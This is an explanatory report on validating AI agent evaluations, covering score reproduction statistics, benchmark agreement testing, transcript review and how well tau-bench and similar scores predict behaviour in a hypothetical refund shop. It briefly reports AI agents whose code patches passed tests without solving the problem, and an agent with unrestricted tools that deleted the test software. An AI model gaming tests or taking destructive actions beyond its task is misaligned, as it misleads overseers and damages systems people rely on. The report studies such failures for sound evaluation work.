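One way to judge the gap is to treat the two scores as independent samples. The standard error is √(0.70 × 0.30/500), or 2.05 points, for the 70% score and 2.15 points for the 64% score. The standard error of the difference is √(2.05² + 2.15²), or 2.97 points, so the gap is about two standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 23 comparisons.

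But that calculation allows for one party having drawn easier tasks, and here both parties ran the same 500. NIST's report on statistical methods, AI 800-3, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed tasks from accuracy on the wider range of tasks they represent. A reproduction concerns only the fixed tasks, so the only relevant chance variation is between runs.

If the agent passes task i with probability pᵢ, the variance of a single run's score is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over all 500 tasks, divided by 500. Tasks that the agent always passes or always fails add no variance. Suppose the agent always passes 240 tasks, always fails 40 and has an even chance on the other 220. Its average score is 70%, and the standard deviation between runs is √(220 × 0.25), or 7.4 tasks, which is about 1.5 percentage points.

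Real agents vary at least this much. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) analyzes 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, using three models and two agent harnesses. The standard deviation of a single run's score was more than 1.5 points, even at temperature 0, the least random setting. If both scores in the constructed example vary by 1.5 points, the standard error of their difference is 1.5 × √2, or 2.1 points. The six-point gap is then 2.8 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 200 comparisons. The gap is therefore stronger evidence of a difference in set-up when both scores come from the same tasks.

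Chance is still a possible explanation. Bjarnason and colleagues got scores that varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. That is the spread across many runs, and two runs chosen at random would seldom differ by as much. The calculation also ignores events that affect many tasks in the same run, such as a temporary slowdown at the model's host.

The team should therefore repeat its run on several days. If five runs average 64% and the developer's figure comes from one run, the standard error of the difference is 1.5 × √(1 + 1/5), or 1.6 points, and the gap is 3.7 standard errors. With a gap that large, the team should look for a cause.

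A close match needs the same care because it can hide faults. If the shop had scored 69% in a single run, the 95% margin on the difference would still be about 4 points either way, so a fault that lowered the agent's score by 5 points could go unnoticed. Two faults can also cancel out, for example when a tight time limit lowers the score and a lenient grader raises it.

### Finding the cause in the transcripts

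The team can't locate the problem from a gap between two scores alone. If the developer has published results for each task, the team can start by reading the transcripts of tasks that passed in the developer's run but failed in-house. In the constructed example, many of the failures might come from one software project whose tests need a package the team never installed. If the failures are spread across the benchmark and end in the middle of an answer, the cause is more likely to be a token limit or an unreliable host.

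*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects faults that evaluators found by reading transcripts. In many agent evaluations, errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failed tasks. Installing missing Python packages raised performance on one cybersecurity test by 10%. A scoring bug in the HCAST benchmark led evaluators to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. Graders sometimes recorded a model's refusal to do a task as a lack of ability. Other faults, such as copied answers, made scores too high.

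Kirgis and colleagues recommend first deciding what the analysis should establish, such as whether a low score reflects low ability. The logs must contain everything needed to judge that, including the agent's full instructions, the tool results and the grader's decision. Next, evaluators write a rubric for recognising the suspected fault, and people check the labels it produces on transcripts that weren't used to write it. Finally, evaluators compare how often the fault occurs in failed and successful attempts. A tool error that is equally common in both probably does not explain the failures. Even a clear association does not prove that the fault caused the failures, so the shop's team should correct the suspected setting, change nothing else and rerun the benchmark.

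Kirgis and colleagues tried their method on tau-bench's 50 airline tasks, using results from 13 models. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which the more capable agents did worse. They then gave two language models the transcripts, the policy and the answer key to judge whether failed attempts should have passed. People made the final decision on every task and found faults in 25 of the 50. The average pass^5 was 40.0% on the remaining tasks, compared with 20.8% on the full set. Removing hard tasks might explain some of that rise, though the researchers identified a specific fault in each task they removed.

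The language models were useful for shortlisting tasks but could not replace human reviewers. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 23 of the 25 that people judged faulty, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 24 of those 25. A team at Amazon separately reviewed the tasks by hand, flagged 24, and agreed with Kirgis and colleagues on 20 of them, so careful human reviewers also disagree about what counts as a fault.

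### Official guidance

NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, describes voluntary practices for language models and agents. The practices follow the order of an evaluation, from choosing objectives and benchmarks to running the tests and then analysing and reporting the results. NIST took comments until 31 March 2026 but had not published a final version by early December.

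The draft asks evaluators to document their settings and look for common bugs, and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. It treats the number of attempts per task mainly as a balance between cost and uncertainty. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement, and reports that its researchers use five per task in their own work. The 70% against 64% example supports that argument when the goal is to reproduce a score. NIST's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* introduces a step-by-step method for building transcript-review tools, which NIST worked on with the UK AI Security Institute and others.

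The most direct official advice on reproducing scores is in *Best Practice* (2026), published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network consists of government institutes in ten jurisdictions, including the UK, Japan and the European Union. *Best Practice*, which builds on the NIST draft, advises evaluators to check that their results are broadly consistent with published scores and to investigate substantial discrepancies, mainly because a host could be serving a degraded version of the model. It excludes agent evaluations from its scope but says that many of its practices apply to them.

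It recommends making the comparison on a small exploratory set of, for example, two to five tasks. A set that small is enough to reveal a model that returns empty answers or cannot call its tools. It is too small to reveal a six-point gap, which is less than a third of one task in a set of five. A team that wants to rule out smaller faults has to run most or all of the benchmark, probably more than once.

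### What a match leaves untested

If the hypothetical shop reproduces a published tau-bench retail score, it has good evidence that its evaluation harness can connect to the model, carry on a conversation, pass tool calls to a database, reset that database between trials and run tau-bench's grader. One run would be weak evidence, because the benchmark has only 115 retail tasks. At a success rate of 80%, two single runs could differ by as much as 10 points by chance.

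Matching a published tau-bench score doesn't test the shop's own refund tasks and graders. If the shop's grader checks the amount of each refund but not which card received it, an agent that refunds the wrong card would pass the internal suite, and the tau-bench score would still match. A match doesn't test the shop's own agent harness either, because a faithful reproduction has to use the harness that produced the published score.

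To test its own graders, the shop needs to have people judge a sample of refund transcripts without seeing the automatic results, and then compare the two sets of verdicts. The sample should include attempts that the graders passed, because an attempt that refunded the wrong card would be among them.

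## What does agreement between an internal test and a public benchmark prove?

Once its evaluation harness works, a team can check whether its own suite ranks agents in the same order as a public benchmark does. Researchers call this benchmark agreement testing. A close match gives only limited support for the internal suite, because most tests of AI models agree to some extent. They also tend to agree least about agents of similar ability, which are usually the ones a team is choosing between.

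### How an agreement test works

The team first chooses a public benchmark as the reference for its own test. It picks a set of agents and runs them all on both tests. Then it computes the correlation between the two sets of results and compares it with a threshold for agreement.

Two rank correlations are common. If there are no ties, Spearman's rho is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of agents and d is the difference between an agent's ranks on the two tests. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of agents that both tests put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

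Suppose two tests rank five agents identically, except that the top two swap places. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so Spearman's rho is 1 − 12/120, or 0.90. Nine of the ten pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so Kendall's tau is 0.90 − 0.10, or 0.80. The same results would therefore pass a threshold of 0.85 if it were applied to rho but fail if it were applied to tau.

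### Three choices that change the verdict

*Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) analysed results from more than 40 benchmarks and found that the measured agreement between benchmarks depends heavily on choices that researchers often make arbitrarily.

Agreement depends partly on which benchmark is used as the reference. The Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard had a Kendall's tau of 0.81 with MMLU, a large set of exam questions, but only 0.36 with LMSys Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better. MMLU is one of the tests that make up the leaderboard, which accounts for some of the 0.81. A company that copied tau-bench tasks into its own suite would inflate its agreement with tau-bench in the same way.

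*Language Equality has a Price* (2026), which tests models in European languages, shows how much the choice of public benchmark can affect agreement when few models are compared. Its ranking of five models had a tau of 0.60 with one public leaderboard, 0.40 and 0.20 with two tests of difficult questions, and 0.00 with a web-browsing benchmark. Five models make ten pairs, and the rankings put between five and eight of them in the same order. Random rankings would match on five pairs on average.

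Agreement depends just as much on the choice of models. When Perlitz and colleagues drew small sets of models at random, the standard deviation of the correlation approached 0.25. For LMSys Arena and another conversation benchmark, MT-Bench, tau ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on how many models they included. Benchmarks agreed less on the order of models ranked close together, and almost never agreed on the top three.

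The threshold for high agreement also varies. One earlier paper set it at 0.7 and another at 0.8. Some researchers correlate the scores themselves instead of the ranks, which gives higher numbers. In Perlitz and colleagues' data, a tau of 0.6 corresponded to a score correlation of about 0.73.

They recommend combining all suitable benchmarks into one reference by averaging each model's win rate (the share of other models it beats). They also recommend testing at least ten models, drawn at random from the full range of ability, and reporting agreement separately for groups of similarly ranked models. A new test counts as agreeing if its correlation with the reference is no more than one standard deviation below the average for other benchmarks, rather than if it passes a fixed threshold. Together, their changes to the reference, the choice of models and the metric cut the standard deviation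 of the results from 0.31 to 0.10.

This makes the verdict more repeatable, but a relative threshold shows only that a test behaves like its peers. If the peers all share a blind spot, a new test with the same blind spot will pass. A fixed threshold can also mislead, because disagreement with other tests is not always a fault. In *Benchmark²*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) treat agreement with similar benchmarks as one part of a benchmark's quality, and call a tau above 0.7 high and one below 0.4 low. The mathematics contest AIME 2024 had the lowest agreement of their 15 benchmarks, at 0.52, but the highest overall quality score, partly because it separated the models well.

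### Why most benchmarks agree anyway

The main objection to agreement testing is that strong models are strong at most things. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (Epoch AI's notes on the analysis give 15 benchmarks and swap the last two figures, but the gap between them is small either way.)

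Agent benchmarks can fit this pattern too. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed 96 model configurations from a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, all with scores on the same 12 benchmarks, including τ²-Bench and the banking tasks of 𝜏³-Bench. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. For the four benchmarks of professional and agentic work, the average of a model's other scores explained 77% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks. It also used Artificial Analysis scores, so the two results are not independent.

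Much of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half of the variation in the dominant factor. Epoch AI points out that one of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for a single dominant factor in benchmark scores. Models may have one underlying ability that helps with every task, or many separate abilities that developers improve at the same time because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look almost the same in both cases. Epoch AI found some evidence for separate abilities in a second, much smaller factor, which was only borderline significant. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on this factor, and models that scored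 high on it did relatively well on agentic tasks and relatively badly on vision and advanced mathematics.

If abilities are separate, agreement among public tests may not extend to tests of skills that no developer trains for, such as applying the hypothetical shop's rule on returning opened kettles.

General ability can also make two tests agree when they share little else. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published tests of persuasion on the same fifteen models. In one test, the model tries to persuade a simulated person to eat less meat, and in another it tries to win acceptance for a subjective claim. The two tests' rankings of the models correlated at 0.56. After the researchers controlled for a general capability score, the correlation was −0.01.

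A correlation of 0.7 between the refund suite and tau-bench would be weak evidence that the suite measures refund handling, because the suite might correlate just as strongly with a mathematics test. The shop can check this by running the same agents on an unrelated benchmark such as that one. If the two correlations are about equal, the agreement with tau-bench is not evidence that the suite measures anything specific to customer service. A test has what psychologists call discriminant validity if it correlates more strongly with measures of the same thing than with measures of other things.

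Model rankings on *AgentVQA* (2026), a benchmark of visual understanding for agents, correlated at 0.44 to 0.67 with rankings on three general benchmarks of charts, images and science questions. Its spatial planning tasks correlated more strongly, at 0.895 across 12 models, with an interactive benchmark of physical tasks. Together, these results are better evidence of what *AgentVQA* measures than the 0.895 correlation alone, though the two comparisons used different sets of models.

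Agreement between agent benchmarks is not always high. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis called Exgentic, which found rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.85 across six varied agent benchmarks. Exgentic attributed this to current agent designs, which it said suit particular kinds of task and do not generalise well. That is compatible with the 0.79 average on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, which runs every model in the same set-up and so leaves less room for differences in agent design. A team that compares whole agents, each with its own harness, can expect agreement to depend more on which benchmark it picks. If an agent benchmark's tasks are nothing like refunds, a low correlation with it would be no reason to doubt the refund suite.

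### CodeReviewBench: one measure transfers, another does not

*CODEREVIEWBENCH* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) compares two tests of AI code-review tools, which read a proposed change to a program and comment on possible problems. The comparison is a good model for validating an internal evaluation against a public benchmark.

The online measurement uses more than 500,000 public pull requests on GitHub. A language model judged whether the developer later acted on each of the tool's suggestions. The offline measurement is a fixed test of 50 pull requests, in which experts labelled 136 issues. Both measurements report precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of a tool's comments that were useful, and recall is the share of the relevant issues that it found. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R).

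Eleven tools appeared in both measurements. Their precision rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.69, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.94. The recall correlation was 0.53, which was not statistically significant, and the F1 correlation was −0.05.

Precision transfers because worthless comments lower it in both measurements, since developers ignore them and experts leave them off their list. Recall depends on which issues count as relevant, and developers and experts differ on that. A developer may put off fixing a real problem that an expert would list, or fix something specific to the project that an expert would not.

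F1 agreed less than either precision or recall. This can happen because F1 depends most on whichever of the two is lower. Online, F1 mainly reflected recall, since precision was on average about 1.5 times as high, but offline it mainly reflected precision, which was about 0.8 times recall. A hypothetical example of two tools with similar ratios shows how this difference can reverse a ranking.

| | Cautious tool | Talkative tool |
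|---|---|---|
| Online precision | 73% | 55% |
| Online recall | 37% | 50% |
| Online F1 | 49% | 52% |
| Offline precision | 50% | 35% |
| Offline recall | 50% | 60% |
| Offline F1 | 50% | 44% |

The cautious tool has higher precision both online and offline, and the talkative tool has higher recall in both. But the talkative tool has the higher F1 online and the lower F1 offline. When Zhang and colleagues recalculated the real scores, giving precision progressively more weight, the correlation rose from −0.05 to 0.55 and then to 0.66.

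The precision result has some independent support. Experts rated 150 comments without seeing how the developers had responded, and the share they judged accurate also correlated with online precision at 0.69. But the interval runs from 0.12 to 0.94, so the two measurements might agree only slightly, and the correlation is too uncertain to justify choosing between tools with neighbouring ranks. Most of the researchers work for Martian, the company that maintains the benchmark, and two work for companies whose tools it tests.

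The results were more encouraging for changes to a single tool. Zhang and colleagues had offline runs from before and after five product updates. For each update, F1 moved in the same direction online as offline, and five matches out of five would happen by chance about once in 32 times. So two tests may agree on whether a new version is an improvement even if they rank competing products differently. That kind of agreement is closer to what the constructed shop needs when it compares a new version of its agent with the old one.

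The shop should also make sure that both tests measure the same thing before comparing their rankings. The refund suite requires an identity check and a clear explanation, neither of which tau-bench grades, so the shop could first regrade its own runs on the final state alone. Agreement on that measure would support the suite's grading of refund amounts, but not its grading of identity checks.

### Close agreement overall, none among the real candidates

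In the constructed example, the shop has four agents it might use, the current version and three possible replacements. It adds six weaker agents to reach the recommended ten and runs all ten on both tests.

| Agent | Refund suite | Rank | tau-bench retail | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 87% | 1 | 82% | 2 |
| Candidate 2 | 86% | 2 | 80% | 4 |
| Candidate 3 | 85% | 3 | 83% | 1 |
| Current version | 84% | 4 | 81% | 3 |
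| Weaker agent 1 | 74% | 5 | 61% | 6 |
| Weaker agent 2 | 66% | 6 | 63% | 5 |
| Weaker agent 3 | 55% | 7 | 50% | 7 |
| Weaker agent 4 | 43% | 8 | 38% | 8 |
| Weaker agent 5 | 30% | 9 | 24% | 9 |
| Weaker agent 6 | 18% | 10 | 12% | 10 |

The squared rank differences add up to 12, so Spearman's rho for all ten agents is 1 − 72/990, or 0.93. For the top four alone, they add up to 10, so rho is 1 − 60/60, or 0. The shop could truthfully report that its suite agrees with tau-bench at 0.93, but that number does not support choosing Candidate 1.

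Statisticians call this restriction of range. Suppose each score is the sum of an ability that both tests measure and a separate part that is specific to one test and includes chance. If the shared ability has variance V among the agents and the separate part has variance U on each test, the correlation between the tests is V/(V + U). With a standard deviation of 20 points in ability and 5 points in the separate part, the correlation is 400/(400 + 25), or 0.94. If the same tests are given to agents whose ability has a standard deviation of only 2 points, the correlation is 4/(4 + 25), or 0.14.

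The persuasion tests show this in real data. Across eight tests that gave reliable results, the average correlation was 0.35 among ten mostly smaller models and 0.00 among five frontier models. Dementaviciute and colleagues note that safety rules mainly concern the most capable models, which are the ones the tests disagreed on.

Individual models can move several places in a ranking even when the overall correlation is very high. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests how well models predict the effects of changes to a company, and its ranking of 12 models correlated at 0.92 with their ranking on real changes. One model still dropped from second place to fifth on the real changes, because the models ranked fourth to eighth there had almost the same score. Leaving out the two changes at US banks lowered the correlation to 0.73.

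The constructed correlation of zero is also weak evidence that the two tests measure different skills. Four agents can be ranked in only 24 ways, so even a perfect match would happen by chance one time in 24. The agents score within three points of each other on both tests, and the margin of error on tau-bench is about seven points, so two tests of exactly the same skill could easily rank them differently. The shop should report both correlations, but it needs more tasks and repeated trials before it can say which agent is best.

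### What to do after each result

If the refund suite and tau-bench agree across a wide range of agents, the shop can probably rule out major faults, such as a grader whose verdicts have little to do with the agents' work. It should then check whether the suite agrees less with an unrelated benchmark, and whether the agreement holds among the agents it might deploy. If both are true, it can spend its remaining effort on what tau-bench does not cover.

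Perfect agreement would be a reason to question whether the shop needed its own suite. If the suite ranked every possible set of agents exactly as tau-bench does, running its 300 tasks would never change which agent the shop chose. An internal suite is useful for choosing agents when it sometimes ranks them differently for a good reason, for example when an agent with a high tau-bench score falls for a fraud common at this shop. A suite with the same rankings could still help if its transcripts showed which step fails, or if its pass rate showed that even the best agent makes too many mistakes on the shop's own requests.

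Zhu proposes a statistical check on whether a new benchmark adds anything. The check removes the trend that comes from release dates, looks at whether the new benchmark still differs from the others, and then tests how well the others predict its scores. This takes far more models than most companies will run. The shop could do a rough version by finding agents that score much better or worse on its suite than expected from their public scores, and rerunning them on new refund tasks. A gap that reappears is probably real rather than noise.

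Disagreement is acceptable when the team knows the reason and has tested it. In one of the persuasion tests, models are told to argue for a false claim. GPT-5.6-Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its answers instead of supporting it, so it scored badly. When Dementaviciute and colleagues counted only the answers that argued as instructed, the test's average correlation with the other reliable tests rose from −0.26 to 0.38. The original scores had partly measured willingness to mislead, which is worth knowing but differs from skill at persuasion.

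The shop can test an explanation in the same way. Suppose 40 of its 300 tasks involve a kind of fraud that tau-bench lacks, and it suspects they cause the disagreement. It can recompute the correlation without them. If the rankings then match, the result supports the explanation, and the shop should put the fraud tasks back because they measure something it needs. If the rankings still differ, the fraud tasks were not the cause. The shop should write down its explanation before running this check, because it is easy to find a plausible reason for any disagreement afterwards.

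When nobody can explain a disagreement, the shop should first check how consistent each test is with itself. It can split a suite's tasks at random into two halves, rank the agents on each half and correlate the rankings. If the halves correlate at r, the usual estimate of the whole test's reliability is 2r/(1 + r). The expected correlation between two tests has a ceiling, which is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For example, if the halves correlate at 0.50 for the refund suite and 0.30 for tau-bench, the reliabilities are 0.67 and 0.46 and the ceiling is 0.55. An observed correlation of 0.4 would then be most of the possible 0.55, and the shop would need to add tasks. For the eight reliable persuasion tests, the ceiling was at least 0.86, so noise could not explain their average correlation of 0.25.

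Adding weaker agents can help separate the remaining explanations. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) ran ten tests of gender bias on ten frontier models and found that the rankings agreed no more than they would by chance. The researchers then added six weaker models. Several tests became more consistent with themselves, which suggests that the frontier models had been too similar to rank. But the tests still did not agree with each other, so they were probably measuring different things. The evidence is limited because each test had only 12 to 40 items and the researchers did not run the two most reliable tests on the weaker models.

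If the refund suite and tau-bench still disagree after these checks, the shop should read transcripts from the agents whose ranks differ most, starting with tasks where a strong agent failed. The cause may be a faulty grader in either test. Until the shop finds the cause, it should not edit the suite to match tau-bench or rely on either test alone to choose between those agents.

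## How well do public benchmark scores predict behaviour in a particular product?

A model that does well on tau-bench may still do badly in the example shop's support service. To find out how often this happens, benchmark results have to be compared with a judgement from outside the benchmark. One of the most direct comparisons comes from programming, where a project's own developers can review the same code that a benchmark scored.

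### Would a project accept the code?

SWE-bench Verified counts a fix as correct if it passes the tests. In a real project, a maintainer (a programmer responsible for the project) also has to accept it. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of how often the two judgements differ.

METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects: two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches (proposed fixes) written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these, 265 had passed the automated grader and 31 had failed. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They either accepted it or requested changes, as in their normal work, and gave their main reason.

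Reviewers often disagree about code, so METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with 34% acceptance would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps together imply that the models averaged about 58% on the automated grader and that maintainers would have accepted their patches on about 23% of tasks, or 33% after the adjustment.

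Some of the rejected patches did not fix the problem, and others broke something else. Many worked but had poor code quality, for example because they were too long or ignored the project's standards. The reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its patches passed the tests without solving the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

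The agents in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better prompting might also fix many of the quality problems, so METR does not conclude that agents are unable to write acceptable code. It also says that benchmarks are informative and remain useful for comparing models. METR found weak evidence that maintainers' acceptance was rising more slowly than benchmark scores, but this trend depended on which models it included.

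Several features of the study could have affected the size of the gap. The maintainers may have recognised some human patches, which would have raised the baseline and widened the gap. They also ignored missing tests, which favoured the agents. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the automated grader. In a small check, it found a wrongly failed patch for only one of 27 issues. OpenAI's audit suggests that overly strict tests are more common than that. If so, the real gap is somewhat smaller. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the 24-point gap may not apply to current models.

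The hypothetical shop could measure its own gap in the same way. Suppose its supervisors review a mix of conversations handled by staff and conversations in which the agent passed the automated check, without knowing which are which. If they approve 90% of the staff's conversations and 72% of the agent's, the adjusted approval rate is 72 divided by 90, or 80%, which would mean that a fifth of the agent's passing conversations fall short of the shop's own standard.

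### A competition with hidden tasks

In 2025, 149 teams registered for a competition to build agents that help maintain industrial equipment such as chillers. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) compares the teams' scores on public and hidden scenarios.

Every agent used the same model, Llama 3 70B. Teams changed how the agent broke a job into steps in the planning track, and how it carried out those steps in the execution track. There were 11 public scenarios, and 11 hidden ones about types of equipment the teams had not seen. The organisers ran each team's best public entry on the hidden scenarios.

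| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams compared | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.0% | 54.6% |
| Average hidden score | 42.7% | 53.2% |
| Rank correlation, public and hidden | 0.69 | −0.13 |

In planning, the public ranking was a fair guide to the hidden one, but the public scores were about 11 points higher than the hidden ones. Part of that gap would be expected even if the hidden scenarios were no harder, because teams could submit up to 50 times and the organisers kept the best result, which favours lucky runs. A shop that keeps adjusting its agent until its tau-bench score rises would get an inflated score for the same reason.

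In execution, the public ranking did not predict the hidden one at all, but 13 teams are too few for a firm conclusion. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* reports a 95% interval for the correlation of about −0.64 to 0.45, and Patel and colleagues call the result only suggestive. The public scores were also coarse, with just five distinct values among the 13 teams. The public leader's score fell from 72.73% in the public ranking to 45.45% in the hidden one, equivalent to passing five scenarios out of 11 instead of eight. If each scenario is a simple pass or fail, that drop is 1.3 standard errors, and chance would produce a drop that large in about one in five comparisons.

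The same team still won the competition, because public scores counted for 60% of each track's result and hidden scores for only 30%. In the planning track, an entry equivalent to the organisers' starter template tied for the top public score. The public leaderboard used too few scenarios to distinguish seriously developed entries from the template.

### Three tests of whether a ranking transfers

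Patel and colleagues propose judging a benchmark's ranking by its predictive validity, which they define as the correlation between agents' ranks on the original tasks and their ranks on different ones. They suggest three tests:

1. **Held-out tasks.** Split the benchmark at random, keeping the same mix of task types in each part, and compare the rankings. This is the mildest test, so passing it means little, but failing it is a serious problem.
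2. **A held-out subdomain.** Rank the agents on every subject area except one, then test them on the area left out. Repeat this for each area. In their benchmark, one round could rank agents on chillers and the other areas, then test them on hydraulic pumps.
3. **Reworded tasks.** Keep the meaning of each request but change its phrasing, rename the equipment, express the dates differently or add irrelevant details.

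The hypothetical shop could run all three tests on tau-bench. First, it could compare rankings on two halves of the retail tasks. Second, it could check whether the retail ranking holds on the airline tasks. Third, it could reword customer messages, for example by changing "I would like to return my kettle" to "kettle bust, want my money back".

Patel and colleagues set thresholds in advance for deciding whether they are wrong. For example, their argument holds only if the correlation is below 0.85 in at least two of the three tests and one of the top three agents drops out of the top five on new tasks in at least 10% of random splits. They have not yet run the tests, and they have no data connecting rankings with real outcomes such as how often operators overrule an agent.

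On PHMForge, an industrial benchmark, the pass rate was 84.1% on bearings but 42.7% on motors. It also fell from 80.6% to 48.6% when requests used the vague wording of real operators. These figures show that a score in one setting can be a poor guide to performance in another. They do not show that agents' rankings change, because every agent might do worse by a similar amount.

Patel and colleagues also sketch a single score for ranking agents:

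PV = αȲ − βσ − γIQR

Here Ȳ is the agent's average score on the original tasks, σ measures how much its rank varies across the three tests, and IQR is the spread of the middle half of its task scores. The weights α, β and γ are still undecided. The formula would need changes for a benchmark with one pass-or-fail attempt per task, because the IQR would be 1 for a pass rate between 25% and 75% and 0 for anything higher. An agent with a 74% pass rate would get the full penalty, and one with 76% would get none.

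### An enterprise benchmark with a different ranking

In *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, Roig (2025) tested agents on routine office work: managing files, finding text, analysing spreadsheets and querying databases. Software filled 19 task templates with new random values, so models could not have memorised the answers. Most of the 35 model configurations attempted 30 versions of each template in each of eight runs, and the study covered about 170,000 test items.

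Roig compared the resulting ranking with two public ones. The first was the telecom part of τ²-Bench, where Llama 3.1 70B came near the bottom even though it was among the better models at office work. Roig does not report a correlation, but the published scores for the 18 models on both lists give a Spearman's rho of about 0.06, so the τ²-Bench ranking was almost useless for predicting how these models ranked at office work.

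The second was an Artificial Analysis index that combines ten benchmarks. The best and worst models on the index were also the best and worst at office work, and across 24 models the correlation between index scores and office work was about 0.56 (rho). Without Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B, it would be 0.86. Claude 3.5 Haiku came second at office work but 23rd on the index, where its score was an estimate. A company choosing a model can't know beforehand which ones will be exceptions.

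Roig concludes that public benchmarks cannot serve even as rough guides to this kind of work, which is too strong a claim for the combined index. The τ²-Bench result is partly explained by the narrow range of scores, 10% to 35% across all 18 models, which makes rankings less stable. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which created the new benchmark. Most of the models were open ones that are now old. The office tasks are themselves a test, so the study compares tests with each other and does not measure how the models performed in real companies.

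### What separates a benchmark from a product?

Caban describes a study by Seshadri and colleagues that compared tau-bench's simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on the retail tasks. Changing the model that played the customer changed agents' success rates by up to 9 points. The simulated customers were more polite than real ones and asked more questions. Tests with them underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Agents also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English, and the difference was larger among older speakers. A shop whose customers speak in many different ways would not see this difference in an average score.

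Small details of a company's tools can change how well a model works. In Roig's tests, a tool for running code returned the message "Code executed successfully with no output". Some strong models took this to mean something had gone wrong, and one sometimes tried to count the words in a file by itself, which always failed. On a database task, giving a column a clearer name and telling agents to inspect the database first raised the average score from 19.6 to 29.3 out of 30. But in one pair of tests on a harder task, similar hints lowered the best model's success rate from 71.7% to 56.2%.

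**Permissions.** Mistakes in a test environment usually do little harm. Roig gave agents largely unrestricted tools, and in one case the software running the tests was deleted and had to be reinstalled. The hypothetical shop has to decide whether its agent may send refunds itself or only propose them, and a tau-bench score does not show how much money the shop could lose by letting the agent send them.

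Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) points out that coding benchmarks leave out a team's private software, its conventions and the instructions it gives its agent. Similarly, Tau-bench supplies one fixed policy for its retail tasks, while a real shop's refund policy may have old exceptions, unclear rules and a returns period that changes before Christmas.

In Roig's tests, turning on step-by-step reasoning raised the success rate of a small model, Qwen3 4B, from 37.8% to 50.5%, but the model wrote about 14 times as much text. Whether the gain is worthwhile depends on the cost of failure. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and staff resolve each failure at a cost of h, the expected cost per request is c + (1 − p)h.

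In the constructed example, suppose resolving a failed request takes $8 of staff time. An agent that succeeds 84% of the time and costs $0.10 per attempt has an expected cost of $0.10 + 0.16 × $8, or $1.38. One that succeeds 87% of the time and costs $0.60 per attempt has an expected cost of $1.64, so the agent with the lower score is cheaper. This assumes that staff notice every failure, and an undetected refund to the wrong person could cost far more than $8.

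Tau-bench restores its database after every attempt, but a shop's records persist and its customers return, so a fraudster who finds a weakness can use it again. A benchmark run can also easily miss rare failures that would occur regularly in a busy product. If an agent makes a serious mistake in one request out of 1,000, a single run of 115 benchmark tasks has an 89% chance of containing no such mistake. A shop with 10,000 requests a month would see about ten of them each month.

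### What only the shop can test

Some behaviours of the constructed refund agent depend on this particular shop's rules, systems and customers, so no public benchmark covers them:

- applying the shop's rule on opened kettles, and switching to a new version of the rule on the day it takes effect;
- checking whether a refund went through when the shop's payment system times out, so that the customer doesn't get paid twice;
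- stopping at the agent's refund limit and handing the case to staff with an accurate note;
- noticing when several accounts submit the same photo of a broken kettle;
- honouring a promise that a member of staff made to the customer last week;
- understanding the nicknames and shorthand that customers use for the shop's products;
- resolving a request for less than it would cost the staff to do so.

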